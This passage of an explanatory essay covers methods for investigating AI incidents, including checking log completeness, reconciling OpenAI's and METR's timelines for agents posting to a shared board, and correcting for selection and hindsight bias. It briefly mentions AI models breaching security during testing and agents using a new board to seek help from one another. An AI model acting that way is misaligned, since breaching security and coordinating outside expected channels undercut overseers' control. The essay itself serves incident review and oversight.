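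People noticed sooner when the event caused a visible disturbance, such as a crash or a failed server. In the invented benefits office, a wrongful payment causes no disturbance, so it is more like the incident at Anthropic and could stay in the log until someone thinks to search for it. The office could give a named person a few hours each month to search for one specific problem, such as empty fields that the software filled with zeros. If the office waits to search until a scandal at another office becomes public, chance will determine when it finds the problem.

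That person would first have to check that the log is complete, and could use METR's method here too. The office could draw 100 letters at random from those it sent to claimants and look for the matching decision for each in the log. If 12 have no match, about 12% of the decisions may be missing from the log, and the office should find out why before it calculates anything from the rest.

The records also need a common timeline, and synchronised clocks are not enough to produce one. OpenAI dates the first message on the agents' new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. METR also describes an agent making test entries there some seven hours before it asked others for help. OpenAI and METR may therefore be describing the same agent, with OpenAI counting a test entry as the first message. Deciding between the two times requires reading the entries as well as their time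 stamps.

Investigators should also write down rival explanations and what evidence would distinguish them. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, because the agents hadn't mentioned a shared deadline. It says it didn't examine the ends of their transcripts to confirm this, so the next investigator knows to look there.

### Selection and hindsight

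Incidents become public only if people discover and disclose them. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Nobody could have written that entry before Anthropic searched its transcripts. Other companies may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

Successful reviews also tend to go unreported. Suppose reviewers stop 95 of 100 serious problems in time and miss five that cause harm. If only those five lead to published investigations, the reviewers will seem to fail every time. Readers can learn from case reports how people misread logs, but they can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

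Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. But if the on-call staff handled 300 alerts that month, a fair judgement of their decision on the 27 June alert depends on how alarming the other 299 looked.

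OpenAI could check this by removing the identifying details from the June alert, mixing it with ordinary alerts from the same weeks and showing them all to security staff elsewhere. If most of the staff would have stopped the test, the warning was clear at the time, unless they would also have stopped dozens of harmless tests, in which case it was much less clear than it looks now.
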